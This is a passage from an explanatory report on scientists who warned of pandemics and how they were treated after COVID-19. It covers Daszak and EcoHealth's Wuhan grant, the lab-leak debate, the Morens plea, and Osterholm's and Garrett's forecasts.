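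The decision on charges fell to Jeanine Pirro, the US attorney in Washington, or to a grand jury if she used one, according to The New York Sun's *Fauci Contempt Referral Easier Said Than Done* (2026). On 18 August, David Morens, a former senior adviser to Fauci, pleaded guilty to conspiring to defraud the United States (Etzel, *Former Fauci aide pleads guilty to COVID-19 conspiracy*, 2026). Nine days later, Raw Story's *Trump officials secretly stall Fauci prosecution over fatal flaw* (2026), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that Trump administration officials who had doubts about the case against Fauci were holding it up. On 21 September, Brandenburg was still urging the department not to prosecute.

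The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,904 adults between 4 and 17 August, a period that began just after the hearing and included the contempt vote. It found that 50 percent were confident that Fauci had given the public trustworthy information about health, down from 55 percent in April. Before that, his rating had barely changed for more than a year. The hearing is the obvious explanation for the drop, although confidence in the CDC, the NIH and the Food and Drug Administration had also fallen since 2024. Thirty-eight percent had confidence in Kennedy, who had been health secretary for 18 months.

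## Peter Daszak: a warner accused of causing the pandemic

The grants that Rand Paul questioned Fauci about went to EcoHealth Alliance, a research charity in New York. Its president, the British-born zoologist Peter Daszak, had been warning about bat coronaviruses since the SARS epidemic, and his warning came closer than any other to what happened. But EcoHealth was also paying a laboratory in Wuhan to study those viruses. The accusation that work he had organised started the pandemic was therefore much harder to dismiss than the accusations against Gates or Van Ranst.

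### What Daszak warned about

EcoHealth Alliance studied how diseases pass from wild animals to people, mostly with money from US government agencies. In 2008 Daszak was the senior author of a paper in *Nature* that counted 335 new diseases, or new forms of old ones, between 1940 and 2004. About 60 percent came from animals, mostly wildlife.

He also studied coronaviruses in particular. In 2005 Daszak, Shi Zhengli of the Wuhan Institute of Virology and their colleagues reported that horseshoe bats in China carry relatives of the SARS virus. In 2013 they described one, named WIV1, that could enter human cells through ACE2, the cell-surface protein that the SARS virus uses. In 2015 their team took blood from 218 villagers living near bat caves in Yunnan, in south-west China, and found that six had antibodies to viruses of this kind, so people were evidently catching bat coronaviruses without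 anyone noticing.

Daszak had warned specifically of coronaviruses from bats in China, whereas Gates had warned of a fast-spreading germ, probably influenza. Daszak did not foresee an outbreak in Wuhan, however. The Yunnan study used 240 blood donors from Wuhan as a comparison group because people in a large city so far from the caves were unlikely to have been exposed to the bats' viruses. None of the donors had antibodies to them.

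At a workshop in 2015, Daszak said that money for vaccines follows media attention, and that scientists should "use that hype to our advantage". His accusers later took up the remark, and David Martin, the main speaker in the second *Plandemic* film, has quoted it as evidence that the pandemic was planned. The remark is a cynical one about fundraising, but it was published in the workshop's proceedings, and researchers in every field seek funding.

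### Hunting for viruses

Daszak thought scientists should find dangerous viruses before they infected people. Field teams would catch bats, swab them and release them. Laboratories would then sequence the viruses' genes, pick out the viruses that seemed able to infect humans, and test them in human cells or mice. Health officials could use the results to monitor the people most at risk and develop vaccines in advance.

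The US foreign aid agency spent about $200 million on such a programme, called PREDICT, between 2009 and 2020. EcoHealth was one of the partners, which together found roughly a thousand new viruses. In 2018 Daszak and others proposed a far larger Global Virome Project. They estimated that mammals and birds carry about 1.7 million undiscovered viruses, and that finding most of them would take ten years and cost $1.2 billion.

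Edward Holmes, Andrew Rambaut and Kristian Andersen, who study how viruses evolve, replied in *Nature* that year that a catalogue on this scale would not show which virus would cause the next pandemic. They wanted the money spent on watching for infections in people. PREDICT ran for ten years without providing any warning of COVID-19, which supports their argument. All three later prominently defended an animal origin for the virus, so a person can reject Daszak's strategy without suspecting his laboratory partners.

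Other scientists thought the strategy was dangerous. The SARS virus escaped from laboratories in Singapore, Taipei and Beijing in 2003 and 2004, and the Beijing accident led to nine infections and one death. In 2014 the epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch and Alison Galvani estimated from US records that a high-security laboratory has about two accidental infections per thousand years of operation. At that rate, ten laboratories working for ten years would have an 18 percent chance of at least one. Most accidental infections don't spread to anyone else, but one with a virus that spreads easily between people could start a pandemic.

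Gain-of-function research, in the broad sense, gives an organism a new or stronger ability. With coronaviruses, this often means building a chimera, a virus that combines the body of one strain with the spike protein of another. The spike attaches to cells, so researchers can use the chimera to test whether the strain that supplied the spike could infect humans. The chimera may also be more dangerous than either parent strain. In October 2014 the US government paused funding for experiments that could be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses spread more easily or cause worse disease in mammals. It lifted the pause in December 2017.

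In 2015 Ralph Baric of the University of North Carolina, working with Shi and others, reported making a chimeric virus that grew well in human airway cells. Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist at the Pasteur Institute in Paris, warned that if it escaped, nobody could predict where it would go. Daszak defended the experiment, saying it showed that the bat virus was "a clear and present danger". Both had a point, because the experiment showed that the bat virus was a real threat by creating a new virus that was also a threat.

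### The Wuhan grant

In 2014 NIAID gave EcoHealth a grant of about $3.7 million over six years, titled "Understanding the Risk of Bat Coronavirus Emergence". EcoHealth passed roughly $600,000 of it to the Wuhan institute.

When NIAID staff asked in 2016 whether some of the planned experiments fell under the pause, Daszak proposed that his team would stop and tell NIAID at once if a chimera grew more than ten times as well as the original virus. The agency accepted. In a later experiment, mice with the human form of ACE2 became sicker from a chimera than from WIV1, and their lungs contained far more viral genetic material for the first few days. In October 2021 Lawrence Tabak of the NIH told Congress that EcoHealth had failed to report this immediately. EcoHealth replied that it had described the experiment in its April 2018 annual report and that NIAID had not objected. It also argued that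 genetic material is not a measure of live virus, and that the difference had disappeared by the end of the experiment.

EcoHealth's reply is partly fair, since NIAID should have read the report. But the safeguard was meant to stop the work before anyone debated how to interpret the numbers, and EcoHealth decided on its own that the numbers did not count.

The NIH also said in October 2021 that the viruses studied under the grant could not have caused the pandemic, because they were too different from the COVID-19 virus. The genetics support this. The COVID-19 virus has about 30,000 genetic letters, and WIV1 differs from it at about 6,000 of them. Even the closest known bat viruses differ from it at about 1,000, the result of decades of separate evolution. Swapping WIV1's spike could not have turned it into the COVID-19 virus. However, the NIH could assess only the viruses that EcoHealth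 had reported. It never obtained the Wuhan institute's laboratory notebooks, and the institute had other funders.

President Trump had ended the grant long before this. On 17 April 2020 a reporter asked him about US money for the Wuhan institute, and he promised to stop it "very quickly". The NIH terminated the grant a week later, and 77 American Nobel laureates protested. In July the NIH formally restored the grant but suspended it until EcoHealth met a list of conditions, which included getting a sample of the virus from the institute and arranging an outside inspection. Daszak said, correctly, that a small charity could not do these things. The grant resumed in 2023 without the institute.

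The health department's inspector general reviewed these events in January 2023 and found that the NIH had terminated the grant improperly and monitored EcoHealth poorly. The auditors also found that EcoHealth had submitted a progress report almost two years late, could not get the Wuhan institute's records and had charged the government about $89,000 in costs that the rules did not allow. In an interview for the World Socialist Web Site's *The indictment of David Morens and the threat posed by the hantavirus* (2026), Daszak cites the finding about the termination and says that "improper" means illegal. That is his own interpretation, and he does not mention what the auditors found about EcoHealth.

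### The *Lancet* letter

On 19 February 2020, 27 scientists published a letter in the medical journal *The Lancet* to support their colleagues in China. They wrote that they "strongly condemn conspiracy theories suggesting that COVID-19 does not have a natural origin". They declared no competing interests.

The campaign group U.S. Right to Know used public records law to obtain emails showing that Daszak had drafted the letter, recruited signatories and wanted to keep it from looking like the product of one organisation. Readers could not tell from the letter that he had been funding coronavirus research in Wuhan, where the outbreak began. In June 2021 *The Lancet* acknowledged that readers had questioned the letter's declaration of competing interests, and published a fuller one from Daszak that described EcoHealth's work in China.

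A spokesman for Daszak said that Chinese scientists were receiving death threats at the time and that the letter was meant to support them. That justified writing a letter, but not leaving out the connection. The letter also failed to distinguish the claim that China had built a weapon from the very different suggestion that a laboratory worker had accidentally caught a bat virus. In February 2020 nobody had enough evidence to condemn the second idea, and for about a year the letter helped make scientists and journalists reluctant to discuss it.

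Early in 2021 Daszak joined the team of international experts that WHO sent to Wuhan to study the pandemic's origin with Chinese scientists. The team called a laboratory accident "extremely unlikely". WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said that the team had not examined the possibility thoroughly enough. Daszak's close knowledge of the Wuhan laboratory made him a useful witness, but he should not have been one of the investigators.

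By then he was also receiving death threats, and someone had sent him a letter containing white powder.

### Suspension and debarment

The House subcommittee on the pandemic questioned Daszak in public on 1 May 2024. Its Republican majority wanted a criminal investigation and a ban on federal funding. The Democrats also criticised his conduct and candour, but said nothing in the evidence linked EcoHealth's work to the start of the pandemic.

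Two weeks later the health department suspended EcoHealth's federal funding, and soon suspended Daszak personally. It cited the late report, the poor monitoring of the Wuhan institute and the missing notebooks. EcoHealth said it would contest each allegation. Daszak had said the report was late because the NIH's online system had locked EcoHealth out, but the NIH found no sign of this in its computer records.

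EcoHealth dismissed Daszak in January 2025, and on 17 January the US Department of Health and Human Services barred him and EcoHealth from receiving federal funds for five years. It had already barred the Wuhan Institute of Virology for ten years. EcoHealth has since closed. U.S. Right to Know's *Indictment of Fauci adviser shines new light* reports that Daszak has started another research charity, Nature.Health.Global.

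The Biden administration imposed both the suspension and the ban, with support from Democrats in Congress. That makes them hard to describe as Republican revenge, which is how one might describe the contempt vote against Fauci.

### Where the origin question stands

The lab-leak hypothesis is that the COVID-19 virus first reached people through an accident at a research laboratory in Wuhan. The main alternative is that it reached people from a bat, directly or through another species, with no laboratory involved. As of 2026, neither explanation has been proven.

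The best evidence for an animal source comes from the Huanan seafood market in Wuhan, which sold live wild mammals. The earliest known patients lived unusually close to it, including those who had never worked or shopped there. Swabs from stalls contained the virus, and some also contained genetic material from raccoon dogs, which can catch it. Two slightly different lineages were circulating early on, which leads some scientists to infer that the virus passed from animals to people at least twice.

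The World Socialist Web Site, in its introduction to Daszak's interview, calls a laboratory origin "a statistical impossibility" because of the two lineages. That claim is far too strong, because it depends on a model of how fast the virus changed, and the model's makers have had to correct an error that weakened the result. The market evidence also has gaps. The raccoon dogs were gone before anyone tested them, so the swabs show that the animals were there but not that they were infected. Doctors also looked for early cases partly by asking about the market, which could exaggerate its importance.

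The argument for a leak begins with the Wuhan institute, which had one of the world's largest collections of bat coronaviruses. The bats that carry the closest known relatives of the COVID-19 virus live more than 1,000 kilometres away, in Yunnan and Laos. The institute handled some bat coronaviruses with fairly light precautions, and in September 2019 it took its virus database offline.

The most troubling document was EcoHealth's own 2018 proposal for a project called DEFUSE. Daszak, Shi, Baric and others asked DARPA, the US military's research agency, for $14 million. They planned, among other things, to put cleavage sites into bat coronaviruses. A cleavage site is a short stretch of the spike where an enzyme in human cells can cut it, which helps the virus enter. The COVID-19 virus has such a site, and none of its known close relatives do. DARPA rejected the proposal, and EcoHealth says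 nobody did the work. Daszak did not make the proposal public, and it leaked in September 2021.

DEFUSE shows that people had the idea, but not that they carried it out. More distantly related coronaviruses have evolved cleavage sites naturally, and nobody has shown that the Wuhan institute had a virus close enough to be the parent of the COVID-19 virus. The distance from the caves is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the first SARS outbreak began in markets in Guangdong, also far from the Yunnan bats that carry its closest relatives.

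Both hypotheses involve a coincidence of location. If the virus came from the animal trade, it happened to appear in a city with a leading laboratory for such viruses. If it came from the laboratory, the first known cluster happened to centre on one of the few places in Wuhan that sold live wild mammals. The second coincidence seems larger, since infected laboratory staff could have started a cluster at any of thousands of shops, offices and stations. This makes an animal source more likely but doesn't settle the matter.

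| Body | Position | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| FBI, 2023 | Laboratory | Moderate |
| US Energy Department, 2023 | Laboratory | Low |
| National Intelligence Council and four US agencies, 2023 | Animal | Low |
| CIA, January 2025 | Laboratory | Low |
| WHO's advisory group, June 2025 | Animal, with a laboratory accident not ruled out | None given |

The CIA had previously been undecided. Spectrum News 13 (2025) reported that the CIA had no new evidence when it changed its view, and that "low confidence" means the intelligence is inconclusive. A five-to-three split among the agencies would therefore tell us little, because they were mostly weighing the same thin evidence.

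The advisory group's 27 independent experts worked for more than three years. According to WHO (2025), they concluded that "the weight of available evidence" suggests an animal source, but China had not supplied hundreds of early genetic sequences, details of the animals sold in Wuhan's markets or information about safety in its laboratories. Health Policy Watch reports that the group found deliberate manipulation of the virus "largely unsupported". One member resigned shortly before the report came out, and three others had their names removed. Twenty-three of the original members have since restated the group's view in a *Nature* article, excerpted in University of Nebraska Medical Center's *COVID's origins*.

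The US government now presents the question of the pandemic's origin as settled. In April 2025 the White House turned covid.gov, which had offered information on vaccines and tests, into a page promoting the lab-leak hypothesis. In June 2026 Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, released a set of documents titled *Fauci Funded Wuhan Lab Research That Sparked COVID*.

The first document on the list does not support that title. It is a May 2020 assessment by Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US government weapons laboratory. U.S. Right to Know's *Newly declassified 2020 intelligence assessment found Wuhan lab's conditions were ripe* says the analysts found that the Wuhan institute had the methods, the viruses and the safety problems that a laboratory origin would require. But they did not conclude that anyone had engineered the virus or that it had leaked. The assessment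 is a good reason to investigate the institute, but it does not show what happened there or that Fauci's grants paid for it.

### The Morens case

David Morens, a friend of Daszak's, advised Fauci at NIAID from 2006 to 2022. On 28 April 2026 federal prosecutors announced charges against him in *Former Senior NIAID Official Indicted for Concealing Federal Records During COVID-19 Pandemic*. They accused him of conspiracy and of destroying and concealing records, charges with a maximum sentence of 51 years in prison. On 18 August he pleaded guilty only to conspiracy, which has a maximum sentence of five years.

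According to Healthcare Journal of Baton Rouge's *Former Senior NIAID Official Pleads Guilty*, Morens admitted that after EcoHealth's grant was terminated in 2020, he and two others agreed to help restore it and to counter the claim that the virus had leaked from a laboratory. He also admitted that they expected requests under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public ask for federal records, and so agreed in writing to use his private Gmail account. They used it to exchange internal NIH information, edit EcoHealth's letters to the NIH's leaders, and pass information to a "Senior NIAID Official 1", whose description fits Fauci.

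Morens also admitted to a conspiracy over illegal gifts. A co-conspirator, whom prosecutors called Co-Conspirator 1, had wine delivered to Morens's home to thank him for "behind-the-scenes shenanigans". Morens then suggested he could deserve it by writing a commentary in a medical journal arguing that the virus had a natural origin. The commentary's arguments could still be right, but readers who knew about the gift would have reason to doubt Morens's impartiality.

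The prosecutors did not name the other two. NOTUS reports that *Politico* used congressional records to identify them as Daszak and Gerald Keusch, a retired professor at Boston University. The description of Co-Conspirator 1 as the holder of the bat coronavirus grant plainly fits Daszak. Prosecutors did not charge either man alongside Morens, and neither has admitted to a crime.

In a February 2021 email quoted by NOTUS, Morens boasted that the agency's "foia lady" had taught him "how to make emails disappear". That September, according to National Review's *Former Fauci Adviser Indicted for Allegedly Concealing Covid-Related Records*, he promised to "delete anything I don't want to see in the New York Times". When House members confronted him with such messages in May 2024, he apologised for his handling of records but denied trying to evade the law, a denial that his plea contradicts.

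He did not admit that the virus came from a laboratory, that he knew of evidence that it had, or that the grant had paid to create it. The plea also does not establish that Fauci knew about the scheme or joined it. ABC News' *Ex-Fauci adviser pleads guilty to plotting to conceal COVID-19 research records* (2026) notes that Fauci was not charged in the case. Judge Paula Xinis set sentencing for 12 November 2026.

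Daszak defended Morens in May, three months before the plea. He said that it was Morens's job to talk to scientists, that the prosecution was vindictive, and that other officials had used private email without being charged. He also said that "suppressing debate in a free speech country is not a crime". That is true, but Morens pleaded guilty to conspiring to hide government records and, unlike most of the officials Daszak had in mind, had written that this was his purpose.

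The politics of the case are still hard to ignore. When prosecutors brought the charges, Axios, in *Trump admin revives COVID origins debate with indictment* (2026), expected them to help the administration argue for overhauling the health agencies and to give Republicans an issue for the midterm elections. Carlson and Stein (2026), in *Former Fauci adviser Dr. David Morens pleads guilty to concealing COVID-related records*, quote Jennifer Jones of the Union of Concerned Scientists, who would not discuss Morens himself but called prosecuting scientists "a classic authoritarian tactic". They also quote Robert Fisher, a Boston lawyer not involved in the case, who thought the charges were solid. Both can be right, since a government may choose whom to prosecute for political reasons and the person may still be guilty.

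### Why suspicion of Daszak was different

Unlike Gates's accusers, who had only a talk and a patent for a poultry vaccine, Daszak's had a grant, a laboratory and a list of experiments, all of which investigators could examine. Investigators confirmed the late report, the weak supervision and the undisclosed interest, but found no evidence that the American grant had produced the COVID-19 virus. They could not settle whether the virus had leaked, mainly because China has withheld the records that might show it.

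Daszak also stood to gain from being believed, because governments that feared bat viruses paid EcoHealth to study them. (AI companies that warn about the systems they build are in a similar position.) Having something to gain from a warning does not make it false, and Daszak was right that bat coronaviruses threatened people. But his stake gave the public good reason to want someone else to check his work, and he repeatedly made that harder.

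Daszak and Morens's concealment is weaker evidence of a leak than it seems, because they had other motives for hiding things. They wanted to save a grant, they expected their emails to reach hostile politicians and newspapers, and Daszak was getting death threats. They might have behaved the same way if the virus had come from a raccoon dog. But the public could not see those motives. People saw scientists dismissing an accusation while hiding their connection to it, which gave even those who had never believed in a plot a sound reason to distrust them.

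## Michael Osterholm and Laurie Garrett: warners with little power over policy

Michael Osterholm and Laurie Garrett had both warned of a pandemic for many years before COVID-19. Osterholm directs the Center for Infectious Disease Research and Policy (CIDRAP), a research and news centre at the University of Minnesota, and Garrett is a science journalist. Unlike Daszak, they had no laboratory partners to defend when COVID-19 arrived, and neither controlled vaccines or research money. Their treatment gives some indication of what happens to people whose warnings prove right but who have little power over policy.

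Osterholm and Garrett had an easier time than Gates, Fauci or Daszak, but Osterholm still received death threats. For a few days in November 2020, when he was briefly close to power, he was a national target.

### Warnings from 1994 to 2017

Garrett's *The Coming Plague*, a bestseller in 1994, warned of new diseases that could spread worldwide. Two years later she won a Pulitzer Prize for reporting on Ebola in Zaire. In 2005 she and Osterholm each wrote an article for a special section of *Foreign Affairs*, and CIDRAP announced that both would brief reporters in Washington. In *The Next Pandemic?* (Garrett, 2005), she wrote that scientists had long expected a flu virus that could infect 40 percent of humanity, and that H5N1 bird flu showed "all the earmarks" of becoming it. H5N1 has not caused a pandemic in the more than 20 years since.

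Osterholm was also thinking of flu, but he wrote more about logistics. That May he explained in the *New England Journal of Medicine* how slowly the world made vaccine. Carlson (2005) noted his main figures in *Preparing for the Next Pandemic*. Making the 300 million doses of flu vaccine needed each year took more than 350 million eggs and at least six months. If a pandemic began the next day, manufacturers could produce at most a billion doses in the first six months. Because he expected world trade to collapse, Osterholm asked in *Foreign Affairs* for a "detailed operational blueprint" that would involve food producers, medical suppliers and the police as well as hospitals.

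The television journalist Ted Koppel called Osterholm's *Foreign Affairs* article "required reading for all Americans", according to Minnesota Monthly's *The Pandemic Prophecy*. In November 2005 President George W. Bush asked Congress for $7.1 billion to prepare for pandemic flu, and Congress approved about half. Osterholm was advising federal officials then, but it is hard to say how much he contributed, because H5N1 was killing people in Asia and many other experts were also raising the alarm.

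In 2017 Osterholm and the writer Mark Olshaker published *Deadliest Enemy*. They called one chapter "SARS and MERS: A Harbinger of Things to Come", and in another they described a flu pandemic that starts in China. According to Rev's *Joe Rogan + Michael Osterholm Podcast Transcript on Coronavirus*, Osterholm said in March 2020 events had followed the flu chapter exactly. He was right about China's lockdown and the broken supply chains, but the chapter described a flu virus rather than a coronavirus.

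### The first weeks of 2020

Osterholm's experience with earlier coronaviruses misled him at first. When he heard about the outbreak in China in late 2019, he thought a coronavirus was probably the cause and that health officials could therefore stop it, as they had stopped SARS. He acknowledged this mistake in MPR News' *Osterholm predicted a pandemic for years* (2025). Within weeks he saw that the new virus spread much more easily, and on 20 January 2020 CIDRAP warned that it would spread worldwide.

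He and his colleagues then offered several medical journals an article arguing that a pandemic was under way. All of them turned it down, according to Audacy's *5-Years Later* (2025), and he made the case in the *New York Times* in late February. Flam (2024), in *'I don't know' is the best weapon science has right now*, adds that the journals went on publishing articles that treated flu as the greater danger. Osterholm was right, seven weeks before WHO called the outbreak a pandemic. The journals rejected his article despite his record of warnings, though an editor could reasonably have wanted more evidence in January.

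On 31 December, Garrett wrote on Twitter that the outbreak "merits watching". She later said that she had wanted to write that her hair was on fire, but had "taken a lot of beatings on social media" from people who accused her of fearmongering, according to UC Santa Cruz's *Pandemics expert urges vigilance as COVID-19 variants spread*. WHO had faced the same accusation after the 2009 pandemic. Garrett's account suggests that hostility towards people who warn of pandemics can weaken the next warning, although she gave it more than a year later. Her calm tweet was also more accurate than the one she had wanted to write, because, as she noted in it, there was no evidence yet that the virus passed between people.

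### Osterholm's forecasts

On 10 March 2020 Osterholm appeared on Joe Rogan's podcast, one of the most popular in the world, though he had never heard of Rogan. The episode had 10.5 million downloads within days, and The National Interest's *Scientist* judged that more people would probably hear his predictions than any statement on the virus by Trump or a CDC official.

| Date | Osterholm's forecast | What happened |
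|---|---|---|
| 10 March 2020 | More than 480,000 US deaths in three to seven months | Just over 240,000 after eight months |
| 10 March 2020 | No vaccine "anytime soon" | US vaccinations began nine months later |
| April 2020 | 800,000 US deaths in 18 months | About 700,000 |
| 31 January 2021 | A wave worse than any before, starting in six to 14 weeks | Cases peaked in April at under a third of January's level |
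| 4 April 2021 | A record number of cases worldwide within two weeks | A record in the week to 18 April |

Osterholm's March forecast of 480,000 deaths was about right in size, but the United States did not reach that number until February 2021, later than he predicted. He also told Rogan to expect 96 million cases and 48 million hospitalisations. It is implausible that half of all patients would need a hospital when only 0.5 percent die, so he probably meant 4.8 million.

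Osterholm made his famous forecast a few weeks later. A journalist excerpted in Genetic Literacy Project's *This virus expert accurately predicted 800,000 Americans would die of COVID* (2021) recalls him saying in April 2020 that 800,000 Americans could die within 18 months. The journalist compared this with a toll of 793,000, but that was in December 2021, after 20 months. Flam gives a toll of about 700,000 for October, when the 18 months ended.

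That is still an excellent forecast. Osterholm says he made a rough calculation from the share of people who might become infected. He doesn't give his figures, but we can reconstruct the calculation. If half of 330 million Americans caught the virus and 0.5 percent of them died, there would be about 825,000 deaths.

Osterholm later began to say that he had made this forecast on Rogan's show. In FOX 9's *Dr. Michael Osterholm reflects on COVID-19 outbreak* (2025), he said he had predicted 800,000 deaths in 18 months on the show. He gave Audacy the same number but over three years, and said he "got panned royally" for it. In Stanford Medicine's *Michael Osterholm on Pandemic Threats, Public Trust, and the Future of Vaccines* (2026), he dated the estimate to late March or early April, which fits the journalist's account. The mistake is minor, but it makes his March forecast look better than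 it was.

Osterholm understood how the virus spread before many officials did, telling Rogan that "just breathing" was enough to transmit it. He was less impressive on masks, replying "Largely, yes" when Rogan asked whether it was nonsense for ordinary people to wear masks and gloves. Fauci had said much the same on television two days earlier, but only Fauci's remark became a lasting national grievance. Osterholm kept arguing that cloth and surgical masks did little compared with N95 respirators, so he never had to reverse himself as sharply as Fauci did. Garrett also played down masks early on and has said she regrets it.

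Conservatives did not particularly object to Osterholm at this point. A week after the Rogan interview, PJ Media's *'Straight Talk'* (2020) recommended it and listed ten lessons from it.

#### The surge that did not come

Osterholm's worst forecast was about the coronavirus variant first found in Britain, later called Alpha. On 31 January 2021, on NBC's *Meet the Press*, he compared it to a Category 5 hurricane offshore. According to TheBlaze, he expected it to sweep the country starting in six to 14 weeks (between mid-March and early May), and said that Americans would then see "something like we have not seen yet in this country".

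Mateus (2021) reported in *Dr. Michael Osterholm warns of massive spring surge of coronavirus* that the country had just been through its worst month, with more than 95,000 deaths. But cases had already fallen by a third, according to The Washington Times (2021). They were still falling sharply on 19 February, when Osterholm repeated his warning of a spring surge in PBS's *Michael Osterholm* (2021). On 4 April he told NBC that the United States was "just at the beginning of this surge".

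Alpha did become the dominant variant in the United States that spring, and Michigan had a severe wave. But national daily cases reached only about 70,000 in mid-April, compared with 250,000 in January, and were below 15,000 by June. Osterholm had correctly predicted that Alpha would spread but misjudged how susceptible the population was. Many Americans had already been infected, and by mid-April half of adults had received at least one dose of vaccine. The Delta wave later that year was serious, but it doesn't make his forecast correct, because Delta was a different variant and arrived after the period he had given.

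The Federalist's *Biden's Notorious COVID Adviser Is Still Fearmongering About 'Category 5 Hurricane' Pandemic* (2021) attacked Osterholm two days after the April interview. It was right to doubt the surge. But it mocked his earlier warnings about South Dakota, which had one of the country's worst outbreaks the previous November, and treated his worldwide forecast as more fearmongering shortly before it came true.

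The false alarm probably did little damage. Osterholm wanted to give as many older people as possible a first dose of vaccine before the surge he expected, even if second doses had to wait, which would have been sensible even without a surge. The false alarm did cost him some credibility. In 2022, when the White House said there could be 100 million infections that autumn and winter, he told CNN that any modelling more than 30 days ahead was "largely based on pixie dust", although his own warning in January 2021 had covered up to 14 weeks. Fox News reported his remark approvingly.

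### The lockdown proposal

In March 2020 Osterholm wrote in the *Washington Post* against a national lockdown. He expected the pandemic to last for years and did not think people could stay at home that long. The following month, in WPR's *Epidemiologist*, he argued that a prolonged lockdown could leave the country unable to produce the basics people need to live. He has since pointed out that Minnesota classed about 82 percent of its workers as essential, so its stay-at-home order could not have stopped the virus.

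By August, Osterholm wanted another lockdown. He and Neel Kashkari, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, argued for one in *Here's How to Crush the Virus*, published in The New York Times. The country was recording about 56,000 new cases a day, or 17 per 100,000 people, which was too many for health workers to trace. Osterholm and Kashkari proposed that the government pay people's lost wages while they stayed at home, and argued that this would spare the economy greater harm later.

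They did not think masks would be enough. California had 3,700 new cases on the day in June when its governor ordered people to wear masks, and an average of 10,231 a day by late July. The order did not stop the surge, but the surge might have been worse without it.

The August proposal became a national controversy three months later. On 9 November, President-elect Biden named Osterholm to a 13-member advisory board on COVID-19. Two days later, Osterholm described the plan to Yahoo Finance. If the government covered the losses of workers, businesses and local governments, he said, "we could lock down for four to six weeks" and bring the numbers down.

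Osterholm retreated the next day. *Biden adviser walks back earlier proposal calling for lockdown* (Tatum and Flaherty, 2020) quotes him as saying late on Thursday, 12 November, that he had "never discussed any of this" with Biden's team and that "nobody's going to support it". Fauci had already said that day that the country would not tolerate another lockdown. On Friday Vivek Murthy, a co-chair of the board, described a system of local restrictions that officials could "dial up or down". On Sunday he recommended "the precision of a scalpel" on Fox News, according to Daily Maverick's *Biden virus advisers say a national lockdown isn't on agenda* (2020). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2020) counted two board members who had publicly contradicted Osterholm.

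Trump had campaigned on the claim that Biden would lock the country down, so the remark was useful to Biden's opponents. The *New York Post* ran an editorial headlined "Joe Biden's Coronavirus Advisers Are Worse Than The Disease", which KFF Health News excerpted in *Biden Can Bring Science Back Home To America*. The editorial mentioned that Osterholm wanted to pay the workers who would have to stay at home, but objected to this too because the government would have to borrow the money.

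Osterholm was advising the president-elect, so people had good reason to ask whether his plan was about to become policy. The president-elect's staff, the board's co-chair and Fauci all rejected it within days, which shows how little power he had. Yet his seat on the advisory board was enough to make people treat his opinion as a threat.

Osterholm's later accounts of his views on lockdowns are incomplete. In 2025 he told Audacy that he had written in March 2020 that "lockdowns will never work", and in 2026 he told Stanford Medicine that he had favoured "snow days", in which hospitals would publish how full they were and people would avoid gatherings for a few days whenever beds ran short. He did not mention the August proposal in either interview. *The Federalist* had some basis for accusing him of flip-flopping, although a short, paid lockdown with a vaccine on the way is different from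 an open-ended one, and a scientist should change his advice when the facts change. He would be more convincing if he explained the change.

### Garrett's sudden fame

In May 2020 the *New York Times* columnist Frank Bruni told Garrett that she might as well change her name to Cassandra, the prophetess in Greek myth whose true warnings nobody believed. *Vanity Fair* had already used the comparison. Bruni (2020) writes in *She predicted the coronavirus. What does she foresee next?* that she was waking each morning to interview requests from countries including Argentina, Morocco and Turkey.

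Garrett told Bruni that the crisis would last about 36 months at best and would come in waves that struck different cities at different times. This was a very good forecast. She had been giving the same figure since February 2020, and WHO and the US government both ended their COVID-19 emergencies 39 months later, in May 2023. Like Gates and Osterholm, she was wrong about vaccines. She could not imagine having one within a year, and it took about seven months.

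She also called Trump "the most incompetent, foolhardy buffoon imaginable". Bruni insisted that she was not partisan and noted her praise for George W. Bush's work on HIV. By early 2021, however, she was a regular contributor to MSNBC, a channel with a mostly liberal audience, and was thrilled that under Biden "the adults are finally in the room". Republicans who knew of her would easily have concluded that she sided with the Democrats.

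Garrett's Twitter following had grown to nearly 240,000, but there is little sign that fame gave her influence over policy. She complained to Bruni in 2020 that nobody at the CDC would return her calls. When Biden's team published its long COVID-19 plan, she called it impressive but pointed out that it did not specify whether the goal was to contain the virus or eradicate it.

### Threats without a plot

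"Death threats are just a way of life," Osterholm told the Star Tribune in early 2021. Detractors called him "Bad News Mike". He told Flam that he had occasionally received hate mail and threats, some against his family, and that one person had claimed to know where his daughter and grandchildren lived.

This was worse than most scientists experienced. *Nature* surveyed more than 300 scientists who had given media interviews about COVID-19. More than two-thirds had suffered trolling or personal attacks (Thompson, 2021, *Death threats, trolling common for scientists who speak to media about COVID*), and 15 percent had received death threats (Genetic Literacy Project, 2021, *Scientists under attack for publicly discussing the science on COVID and vaccines*). The true figures may be lower, since scientists who had been abused had more reason to respond. Osterholm was among the worst treated,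 though he had not run an agency or ordered anyone to do anything.

There is less evidence about Garrett. She said she was called a fearmonger before the pandemic, but neither Bruni nor UC Santa Cruz mentions threats against her. Both were profiling her work, so the omission is only weak evidence that she received none.

Neither Osterholm nor Garrett became the subject of a large conspiracy theory, though conspiracy theorists could have used plenty from both careers. Osterholm had published a chapter about a pandemic from China less than three years before one began, and had spent nine years on the government's advisory board for risky biological research. Garrett had been a consultant on *Contagion*, a 2011 film about a pandemic caused by a bat virus. Some people may well have accused them of planning COVID-19, but no accusation reached nearly as many people as the stories about Gates did,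 and no congressional committee set out to prosecute either of them.

Osterholm has also stayed out of the fight over where the virus came from. He thinks the evidence somewhat favours an animal source, accepts that a laboratory accident is possible, and tells people to "move on" because nobody will ever know. This answer can annoy both sides, but it gives neither much reason to treat him as an enemy.

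There seems to be no polling on Osterholm to compare with KFF's on Fauci, so nobody knows how much trust Republicans lost in him. He was also much less famous than Gates or Fauci, which gave him some protection from backlash.

### An audience, but no authority

Osterholm gained from the pandemic in other ways. A month after the Rogan interview he had his own podcast, which listeners had downloaded 6.5 million times by October 2024. Fans bought T-shirts that read "What Would Osterholm Do?", though he says he loudly protested their sale. Fauci tested ideas on him, and Ashish Jha, Biden's COVID-19 coordinator, sometimes called him for advice.

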